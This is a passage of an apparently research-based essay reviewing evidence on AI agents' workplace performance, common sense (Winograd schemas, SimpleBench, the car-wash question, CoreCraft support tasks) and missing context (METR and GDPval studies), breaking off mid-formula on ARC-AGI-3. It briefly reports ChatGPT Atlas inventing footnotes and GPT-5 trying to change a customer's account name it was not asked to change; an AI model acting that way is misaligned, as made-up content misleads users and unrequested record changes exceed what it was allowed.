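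The essay's author therefore tried the agents then available on three of his own tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article from data he supplied. After giving about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, he still thought it would be easier to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of a finished article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

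Of the three tasks, only the article clearly involved unwritten knowledge, because Claude didn't know enough about how the author likes to write. He thought its data analysis and graphs were also a problem, and that supplying his preferences shouldn't be very hard. Copying a footnote doesn't require years of experience at Epoch. Three tasks are a tiny sample and the models are now old, but the trial suggests that people can blame missing workplace knowledge for failures caused by the model's own weaknesses.

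Epoch AI also warns against predicting that a job will disappear once AI can do its most visible task. If AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff's work would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The next bottleneck is often hard to identify in advance.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far such bottlenecks reduce the benefits of AI in programming. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately. Autocomplete and coding agents together increased commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save, by 180%. The number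 of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the numbered versions they publish, by only 30%.

Some of the extra activity could reflect when people adopt a new tool rather than the tool itself. Demirer and colleagues checked this with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect. Docker, another programming tool without AI, raised commits by about 23%, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the result.

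They describe programming as a chain in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit their autocomplete results, the next stage's output is multiplied by

1/∛(0.25 + 0.75/*A*³).

Tripling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 53%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 59%, because somebody still has to check the code and fit it together. The gain shrinks again at each later stage. In the data, autocomplete raised the number of lines changed by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

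The "human effort" in this formula could stand for several things. A reviewer might be slow because only she knows why the old code was written that way, which would be missing knowledge. The firm might have three times as much code to check and no more reviewers, or still release new versions only once a quarter, which would be slow reorganisation. Or the AI's code might be full of mistakes. Any of these would shrink the gains from stage to stage in much the same way, and the study can't distinguish between them because it measures only how much code passes through each stage. It also relies on public projects, so it covers little of the internal company software where unwritten knowledge probably matters most.

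Better tools seem to have reduced the losses. Coding agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by about 20%, twice as much as autocomplete, though both estimates are imprecise. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This rise is hard to explain if the limits are entirely in workplaces, because few teams reorganise in the week a new model is released.

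More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them, though Hayek might have suspected that the developers didn't know what people wanted.

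A firm could run an experiment to distinguish between some of these explanations. Its senior programmers could write down the reasons behind the code for a random half of its projects, and the firm could give those notes to the agents and reviewers. If releases rose much more on those projects, missing knowledge had been limiting releases. If they rose only after the firm hired more reviewers or published new versions more often, the main problem was how it organised the work.

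## Do current systems have common sense?

Any leading language model can explain what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, but people disagree about what such answers show. The model may have learned something about glass and hard floors that it could use in a new situation, or its training data may have included so many similar questions that it can answer this one and little else. Critics call the second case recall, although they rarely mean that the model repeats a sentence word for word.

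Common sense is hard to separate from recall of familiar cases, because people also learn about glass by encountering broken glass. In practice, the important measure is how far a case can differ from familiar ones before a system's answers go wrong. Common sense also includes applying knowledge without being prompted, which a question about a bottle can't test because the question is itself a prompt.

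### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped nobody could pass by recall. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In the best-known pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the other ends in "small" instead. Readers take "it" to mean the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, apparently because they know about sizes and containers. A program is given one sentence from a pair, picked at random, and has to choose which of two nouns the pronoun refers to. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example.

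Levesque relied on two features to prevent programs from using word statistics to find the answer. The halves are almost identical, so any clue in the shared words points to the same noun in both and is wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun would score 50%, the same as guessing. The word that changes could also be a clue, so he ruled out pairs in which it goes more naturally with one of the nouns. For example, a racecar that passes a school bus because it was going "fast" is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

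*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. The man who wrote most of the pairs and the student who built the first system to do much better than chance both worked on the paper. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for already published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

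Language models then passed the test within about three years. A model can take the test by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn and choosing the sentence it gives the higher probability. In May 2019 Kocijan's system scored 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences, and in November another system reached 90.1%. People usually score a little over 90%.

The 90.1% system had trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid crowd workers. WinoGrande's makers wanted a test that models couldn't pass with shortcuts, so they trained simple classifiers on the problems and removed those that the classifiers usually got right, which left 12,282. But the filter often removed one half of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues report that 56% of the remaining problems have no partner. Levesque designed the pairs to stop programs from answering by word association,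 and a problem without a partner loses that protection. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program has to say who had terrible nerves, which it can do just by associating "anxiety" with "nerves". A later system scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people.

Kocijan and colleagues don't accept these scores as proof of common sense. Some of their reasons concern the test itself. About 14% of the original sentences, though carefully written, could be solved from simple word associations. The scoring was also lenient, because it gave credit for getting only one sentence of a pair right. A program that ignores the changed word gets one sentence right in every pair, so it scores 50%, but it would score zero if it had to get both right. When other researchers tightened the scoring and removed further shortcuts, the language models of the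 time performed significantly worse.

Their other main reason would apply even to a perfect test. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it to do so. But people also use the rule about large objects and small containers to pack a suitcase, follow a film or load a lorry, and a model that applies it to pronouns might not apply it anywhere else. Leora Morgenstern, one of the group, told Communications of the ACM that text statistics had captured the information needed for the pronouns, and that this reflects part of people's common sense. So the models had probably learned some real knowledge, but the test couldn't show how widely they could use it.

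Several researchers had warned the group before anyone passed the test, which suggests that the group didn't change its standard just because a system had met it. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter predicted by email that the test would inspire clever techniques for this one kind of sentence but no progress on the problem of understanding.

One of their complaints is out of date. Models in 2022 often chose the right noun but couldn't pick out the correct explanation, whereas current models explain their answers fluently. The suggested remedy was longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a document or carrying out an unfamiliar job from spoken or written instructions, but these are much harder to mark.

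### Trick questions about everyday life

SimpleBench keeps the multiple-choice format but makes the questions misleading. One published question gives several lines of arithmetic about when someone put ice cubes into a frying pan, mentions that the pan is frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes are left. The answer is none. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times. Guessing would score about 17%.

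OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025 the benchmark listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and a newsletter by Doroshenko reported 81.9% for Claude Fable in June 2026. The human score is 83.7%, and SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still stated in November 2026 that people beat every model. That claim is probably out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on 8 September, though it marks both figures as unverified.

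The human figure comes from nine members of the public who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five points even before allowing for differences between people, so a three-point lead in either direction is too small to mean much. The best models now do about as well on these questions as those nine people did.

They do so with some help, though. The standard instructions that Epoch AI quotes tell the model to reason step by step and pick the most realistic answer. That is a hint that the arithmetic might be a distraction, and an AI office assistant gets no such hint before it reads an email.

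Karpathy's car-wash example comes from a question that spread early in 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that a conspicuous detail (the short distance) leads the model to overlook an unstated requirement (bringing the car). In one reply reproduced in the paper, the model writes that the question is trickier than it sounds and then recommends walking.

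*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes the most careful test of this. The researchers asked seven models the question in six different wordings and measured the probability each model gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its immediate answer. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings. On average, even the least confident of these six gave "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive". Across the car wash and two similar scenarios, the six models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

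Testers often reword a question to catch recall, expecting a model that has only memorized the answer to fail when the words change. These six models gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question every time, so rewording has to be combined with changes to the facts, which the researchers also made. When they hid or contradicted the distance, every model's answers shifted towards driving. Changing the goal of washing the car had a smaller effect, in no consistent direction, even though the goal determines the right answer.

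They also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. For a coffee shop, the preference for walking should fall as the distance grows. For a car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so the curve should be flat. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer in all six wordings. It leaned more towards driving than the other models did, but its preference still varied with distance as though the car were irrelevant. Anyone who had asked it only the standard question would have credited it with common sense. This is probably the best illustration so far of why a correct answer isn't enough to show common sense, but the models had to answer immediately, whereas current models usually reason in writing first.

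Reasoning before answering seems to help a great deal. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question twenty times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, it never recommended driving. It recommended driving in 30% of attempts when Jo supplied details such as the car's model and where it was parked, in 85% when Jo instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, and in 95% when Jo did both.

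Sonnet 4.5 therefore already had the knowledge it needed. Instructions that never mention cars can't teach a model that a car has to be present to be washed, but they can make it state the goal before it chooses. The failure was in using the knowledge, which is the half of common sense that Brachman and Levesque emphasize. The improvement also counts against the strong version of the recall theory, because there is no reason the instructions would help a system that had only memorized answers.

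The improvement is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 attempts when given only the four-part instructions. When the same instructions were placed inside each of two long prompts of the kind companies use in real products, the model recommended driving in six of twenty attempts with one prompt and in none with the other. Deployed assistants nearly always have long prompts, so a test with a short prompt may overstate how well they will perform.

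### Common sense at work

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has looked for common sense in longer tasks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, January 2026) reports models' results on 150 customer-support tasks at CoreCraft, a simulated shop that sells computer parts. The agents could search the shop's records of customers, orders and products, and another model marked their work against criteria written by people. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%, only four points more than GPT-5.

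Ritchie and colleagues read through the failures and sorted them into five levels:

1. Tool use. GPT-4o had to find urgent support tickets, and entered "high" in the field for a ticket's status when there was another field for its priority.
2. Planning. Two weaker models needed a product's ID number and put its name in that field, because they skipped the step of looking the number up.
3. Adaptability, which is changing course when a step fails.
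4. Groundedness, or keeping to the facts at hand. Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the date as September 2025, but it searched for the previous August's orders in 2024.
5. Common sense, by which they mean working out what the instructions and messages leave unsaid.

The weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and the stronger ones at the last two. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that common sense is now the main bottleneck for the best models.

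Ritchie and colleagues' leading example is a request to find tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. GPT-5 found the message but didn't flag it. The researchers argue that this was plainly a return because the customer had the goods.

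In another case, a customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself so that the shop could look her up, but GPT-5 took this as an instruction and tried to change the name on the account.

Neither example is entirely clear-cut. A clever stranger on her first day might wonder whether this shop treats an unauthorized purchase as a return or as fraud, and the answer is contextual knowledge. Sarah Kim's sentence is oddly phrased, but a sensible employee who was unsure would ask before changing a customer's record.

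The researchers based the levels on their own reading of the failures. They left counting the failures at each level to future work, so "main bottleneck" is an impression, though one based on reading many transcripts. Common sense is also the last level, and it tends to include whatever the other levels don't cover. One example is a search through August's orders one day at a time, which was slow but might equally count as poor planning. Surge also has a commercial interest in finding gaps that more training data could fill.

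Surge AI describes a clearer failure on a later, harder set of CoreCraft tasks. An employee asked the agent whether a customer qualified for the top loyalty tier. If she didn't, the agent was to work out how much more she needed to spend and recommend products costing more than that. GPT-5.2 correctly found that she had spent $12,083 in a year, far above the $5,000 required. It then reasoned that she needed to spend another $0 and made eleven more tool calls to recommend products priced above $0. Avoiding this mistake required no knowledge of the shop. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same task, saw that she already qualified and stopped.

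In February 2026 the leading models solved around 30% of this harder set, and GPT-5.2 solved just over 40% at its highest effort setting. By late November Claude Fable 5.1 was solving 77.4%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard page. If Surge hasn't changed the tasks since then, the best score nearly doubled in nine months, and a failure like the $0 recommendations is weak evidence of what the newest models do.

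However, such scores can rise without any gain in common sense. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of the shop's tasks, rewarding each attempt by the share of the experts' criteria that it met. Its score on 150 tasks it hadn't seen rose from 25% to 37%. Its score also rose from 19% to 26% on Toolathlon, a test that covers 32 different applications, so some of what it learned applied outside the shop. But the improvements Mehta and colleagues noticed were in doing steps in the right order, applying conditions such as date ranges, and writing clearer replies. These all raise the score, but a person could get better at them without gaining any common sense.

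### Impossible events on video

The tests so far use text, but people learned much of what they know about the physical world by watching it. Psychologists study this knowledge in babies by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. IntPhys 2 (2025), from researchers at Meta, adapts this method for machines. Its computer-generated videos come in matched possible and impossible versions. Each impossible version breaks one of four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape and colour, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other.

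People got nearly all of these right, but most of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A system that can describe the rule in words can therefore fail to notice when a film breaks it, as LeCun would expect of a model that learned mainly from text. The result dates from June 2025, before the release of any of the models that now lead SimpleBench and CoreCraft, so it is better evidence that a gap between the two abilities can exist than of how large it is today.

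### How far people agree

All these comparisons assume a human standard. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They asked 2,046 people about 4,407 claims, including whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim counted as common sense to the extent that people agreed about it and knew that they did.

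Plainly worded factual claims about everyday physical reality came closest to this ideal. People agreed much less about other kinds of claims. Whiting and Watts also measured how much common sense a group shares, by finding the fraction *q* of claims that a fraction *p* of people all share. They found that when *p* is more than a small fraction, *q* is small, so most of what any one person regards as common sense is apparently not shared by everybody.

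This affects some tests more than others. Practically everyone would agree that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, or that ice melts in a hot pan, so a model that gets these wrong lacks something that people share. Agreement on how to file the refund request is less certain, and Ritchie and colleagues don't report asking a group of ordinary employees to do the tasks. A model that departs from the marking scheme on a question like that may differ from the average person no more than that person's colleagues do.

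It also means that perfect scores are the wrong target, since the nine people who took SimpleBench presumably had common sense and still missed about one question in six.

### What would separate knowledge from recall

The Winograd sentences and the car-wash question both lost much of their value as tests once they became famous, because later models could have trained on them. By mid-2026 at least four papers had discussed the car wash, so a model that now recommends driving may simply have trained on one of them. A better test would use everyday situations written after the model's training ended and kept private. Each would come in two versions, like the car wash and the coffee shop, with the same tempting detail in both and the decisive fact in only one. If each version had six wordings, a model that guessed between two answers would get all twelve right about once in 4,000 tries. The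 testers would also put the questions to a group of people and keep only the questions that nearly everyone answered the same way.

Some of the situations should also come up during a longer job, with no question to draw attention to them. For instance, an agent planning a manager's Saturday might book the car wash for ten o'clock and then have to notice that her husband is taking the car to the airport at nine.

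A model that relies on recall should do best on situations that resemble published ones, do worse as the resemblance fades, and be misled by tempting details. Recall would be a poor explanation if a model did as well as people on unfamiliar situations, both in questions and in longer tasks, and changed its answers only when the decisive fact changed.

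## How much does missing context hold systems back, and can it be supplied?

An assistant that books the wrong restaurant may have lacked the information it needed, or it may have had five years of emails about client dinners and used them poorly. In the first case, somebody has to record the information or answer questions, and a more capable model won't help much. In the second, adding more records could even make things worse. Most tests don't separate these two problems. The few experiments that deliberately withhold or supply information are mainly about software, because programming projects have unusually good records.

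### Newcomers to a project

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines context as information that experienced employees use for a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. When a software package breaks, for example, its maintainer remembers similar bugs and knows where in the code to look and whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

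METR timed the maintainers of one of its own code repositories on five real issues from that repository. It also timed outside contractors on four pieces of this work. The contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes on three jobs that each took a maintainer 5 minutes, and 113 minutes on a job that took a maintainer 20. They were roughly 5 to 18 times slower, and the work that took 113 minutes still needed changes before the maintainers would accept it.

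In all four cases the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. Four pairs are very few, but the extra time looks more like a fixed period of getting to know the project than a constant handicap. A contractor who stayed for a month would do most of that learning only once. A language model has fixed weights, so it may have to learn the project again in every session unless the harness saves good notes, although it reads much faster than a person.

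Some of the contractors' difficulty came from not knowing things unrelated to the project, such as what DVC (a tool for managing data) and bootstrapping (a statistical method) were. Plenty of other outsiders would have known these. The models that METR tried, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. In about thirty attempts, they never completed one of the maintainers' easiest jobs, which was to add simple comments to ten files.

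The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. This affects how to interpret METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take skilled people, most of whom were outsiders to the work. At the ratios METR found, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a maintainer only about 3 to 11 minutes. If the extra time outsiders need is really fixed, though, the difference matters less on long tasks, since an extra 80 minutes hardly changes a job that takes two weeks.

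### Shortening the instructions

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) deliberately shortened the test's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work, as in the main test. GPT-5 did worse than it had with the full prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled particularly to work out the context.

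The three kinds of omitted detail differ in how far GPT-5 could have recovered them. It could have found the data by opening the files, and working out an approach is partly a matter of improvisation. But it could only guess at a client's preferred format, because the test gave it nobody to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues report results on the shortened prompts only for GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show whether the missing detail would have hurt a human professional's performance as much.

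In a separate experiment, they added information by giving GPT-5 a page of general advice, such as to avoid characters that display badly on some computers and to convert every slide to an image and check for cut-off text. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The rate at which graders preferred its work to the human professional's rose by 5 percentage points.

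This improvement took little effort, and it suggests that a firm could gain something just by writing down its house rules. But the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 therefore often produced badly formatted slides even though it had been told the checks were mandatory and had the means to do them.

### Developers working on their own projects

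In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with software developers who already had plenty of context. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

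The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Missing context is a plausible cause of the slowdown. A developer who knows her project can make a small change in five minutes, but if she hands it to a model, she has to explain what she knows or correct the result. However, the trial didn't vary how much context the models had about each project. Waiting for an answer and checking it take time even when the model has the context it needs, so the 19% slowdown can't be attributed to missing context alone.

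METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks.

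Between the two trials, AI may have gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up. Nobody had set out in the meantime to write down everything they knew about their projects, so if the change is real, either the tools had become better at finding what they needed or the developers had learned which work to give them. Either way, missing context was less of a fixed barrier than the first trial had suggested.

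### Code that passes the tests but isn't accepted

In a smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 issues from two of the projects in the first developer trial. Its code passed the tests written by the original human programmers in 38% of attempts. The researchers examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without further work.

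Of these 15 submissions, four had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for an average issue. This is a rough guess, because the researchers were not the original programmers and were working from a comparison of the agent's code with the human version.

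The agent seems to have had access to most of the context it needed. METR reviewed all 18 issues and found none that required private knowledge, because the two projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public. The agent could probably have learned most of the standards it failed to meet by looking at neighbouring files. However, it had only a basic harness, and METR thought that better prompts and tools might close much of the gap.

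METR followed this with a larger review in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real issues in open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects judged 296 changes written by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The benchmark's automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes, and METR included the other 31 to check whether those tests were rejecting good work.

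Maintainers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change over time. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. If maintainers turn down about a third of good work, even a flawless model would get only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

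METR's figures imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 57% of the issues on average, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 22%. The adjustment raises the 22% to about 33%, which leaves a gap of about 24 percentage points. Even then, the test scores taken at face value greatly overstate how much of this work was ready to use.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human changes had generally been through rounds of comments and revision. METR made things easier for the models in other ways, by removing debugging files they had left behind and telling the maintainers not to mind missing tests.

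The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the code was of poor quality, it broke something else, or it didn't fix the problem. Only some of these rejections relate to context. Code that ignores a project's conventions might be good elsewhere, but a change that doesn't fix the problem is wrong in any project. METR's "code quality" category covers both breaches of a project's standards and plain verbosity, so the study can't show how many rejections came from not knowing the project.

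METR warns against treating the gap as a basic limit on what AI can do, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems with quality and project standards. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but this largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release.

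These projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, yet their current maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the context a newcomer lacks is apparently the preference of whoever reviews the work, and no written guide would cover all of it. The maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so they mostly disagreed about finishing touches.

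Test makers also leave out necessary information by accident. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test with longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In some, hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt never mentions and nobody could reasonably infer. In others, the tests are so lax that incomplete work passes.

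OpenAI says part of the problem is that the code in the tasks often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the task description, the final code and the tests don't always match. Its auditors tried to separate requirements that were missing from those that a programmer could have worked out by studying nearby code. If a model fails because a requirement was missing, it had no access to the context it needed and isn't at fault, whereas a model that fails because it didn't read the nearby code had that access and didn't use it.

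### Whether systems use what they have

METR's time-horizon research includes a simple case of agents not using information available to them. The instructions for one task mentioned a file that explained how to use an unfamiliar programming interface. The agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after they got an error. People often skip the manual too, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the models regularly tended to assume they already knew how to do a task and to reconsider only after failing. The study tested the best models of early 2025 and older ones.

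*CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, gives a model everything it needs in its context window, so it doesn't have to search, and tests whether it can learn from that material. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, such as the laws of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented or altered much of the material, or chose obscure sources, so that a model couldn't rely on its training. The ten models in the study solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

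These scores make the models look worse at learning than they probably were. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every one of the experts' criteria, and there are about 17 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 17%

of the tasks. So a score of 17% doesn't mean that a model learned almost nothing from the material. It could have learned most of it and missed one or two points each time. In ordinary work that can still ruin the result, as it does when an assistant gets everything about the client dinner right except the address.

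*LongMemEval* (2024) tests long-term memory with 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, including some about facts that the user later changed. GPT-4o answered about 87% correctly when given only the conversations that contained the answer, but about 61% when given a full history of about 115,000 tokens. The answer was in the context window both times, so the drop came from having to find it among everything else.

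A longer context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use what is in it. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and *LongMemEval* and *CL-bench* both tested systems that developers have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the newest models learn from context. The methods are more useful, especially that of *LongMemEval*, which separates finding a fact from answering with it. Most tests of office work can't do this.

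Neither test covers the kind of learning Patel wants from an assistant, because the questions have answers that somebody wrote down in advance. A system could remember every comment an editor made, word for word, and still not know what she would say about the next draft.

### What tests of economic value leave out

The best-known tests of professional work largely avoid the problem of context. Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), examined GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. In all three, the system receives one prompt and submits one set of results, whereas a real client would answer questions, change her mind and comment on a draft.

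GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give AI systems the relevant information and little else. This is fairly realistic for freelance work, where a client often sends a self-contained brief to someone she has never met. It is less realistic for employees, who handle many files and several tasks at once. The GDPval paper notes that the benchmark also excludes work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people.

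APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, has messier tasks than GDPval. They come with a file system that contains the necessary documents along with duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%. On GDPval, the best model matched or beat the human professional 74% of the time. Task length doesn't explain the difference, because APEX-Agents tasks take a professional about two hours on average and GDPval tasks about seven.

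The clutter may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests differ in other ways. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and it marks answers against a list of facts instead of comparing them with a person's work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that its harness holds models back, because it makes them manage 79 tools, many of which just repackage software that the models already know how to use. A fairer comparison would run the same tasks with and without the irrelevant files.

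Even APEX-Agents separates its tasks from the policies, habits and strategy of a real firm. A system could therefore get full marks on all three tests without showing how it would handle an instruction to book "the usual place". Brand and Burnham expect that high scores would lead professionals to delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but they don't think such scores would show that AI could take over whole jobs.

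### Separating access from learning

The evidence partly supports both explanations. Withholding information made GPT-5 perform worse, and the contractors' times show that a lack of information can greatly slow people down too. But access to information isn't enough, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to meet the standards of well-documented public projects and GPT-4o lost track of facts in its context window. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improved code quality and the more favourable results of METR's later developer trial suggest that newer systems make better use of the information they have.

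The evidence doesn't show how well a system can learn a project's standards from examples, as a new employee does. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same knowledge in different forms. The maintainers of a software project would comment on twenty earlier changes, then write a page of rules summarizing their comments. Agents would then work on twenty new issues in three groups: one with only the issues, one with the issues and the comments, and one with the issues and the rules. The maintainers would judge all the results without knowing which material each agent had.

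If the agents with the rules did much better than those with only the issues, missing information had been holding the agents back. If the rules helped a lot but the comments didn't, the agents could follow a standard but couldn't work it out from cases. A firm could then pay someone to write the rules, at least for standards that people can put into words. If neither the comments nor the rules helped, the important knowledge might be missing from both, or the agents might be unable to use it. Programmers new to the project would need to do the same work under the same three conditions, because the maintainers' comments might be too obscure for anybody to learn from.

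The researchers could also let newcomers and agents work through the issues in order, with feedback after each one, and let the agents keep notes. METR's contractors needed about an extra hour for each job, but a newcomer's extra time should shrink as she gets to know the project. If an agent made the same mistakes on the twentieth issue as on the first, even though its notes contained the maintainers' corrections, the problem would be that it failed to learn from context, not that it lacked access to it.

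## Can systems act when no method is given?

People seldom do a job by carrying out a complete plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave the example of a canoeist who stops above some rapids and plans a route between the rocks. Once she is in the rapids, she reacts to the current and relies on skill. Suchman called plans resources for action. The canoeist's plan puts her in a good position to use her skill, but it doesn't determine what she does.

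Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it chose the next instruction by inferring from the machine's sensors how far the user had got. The sensors registered little more than button presses and the movement of lids and paper, so the system could miss mistakes that anybody standing beside the user could have seen. If a mistake happened to trigger the expected sensor, the system moved on to the next instruction, and the user took this as a sign that all was well.

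An AI agent is less tied to a plan because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. How well it copes without a method depends on what is missing. If the rules of the situation are unknown, it has to experiment. If a known method stops working, it has to detect the failure and find another. If the goal is vague, it has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Working out unknown rules

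*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games built to test whether a system can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The testers tell the model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

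The player therefore has to press keys to see what changes, infer the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The designers relied only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and tend to fall, and left out words, numbers and pictures of real things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

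The score measures how efficiently a system learns as well as whether it wins. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

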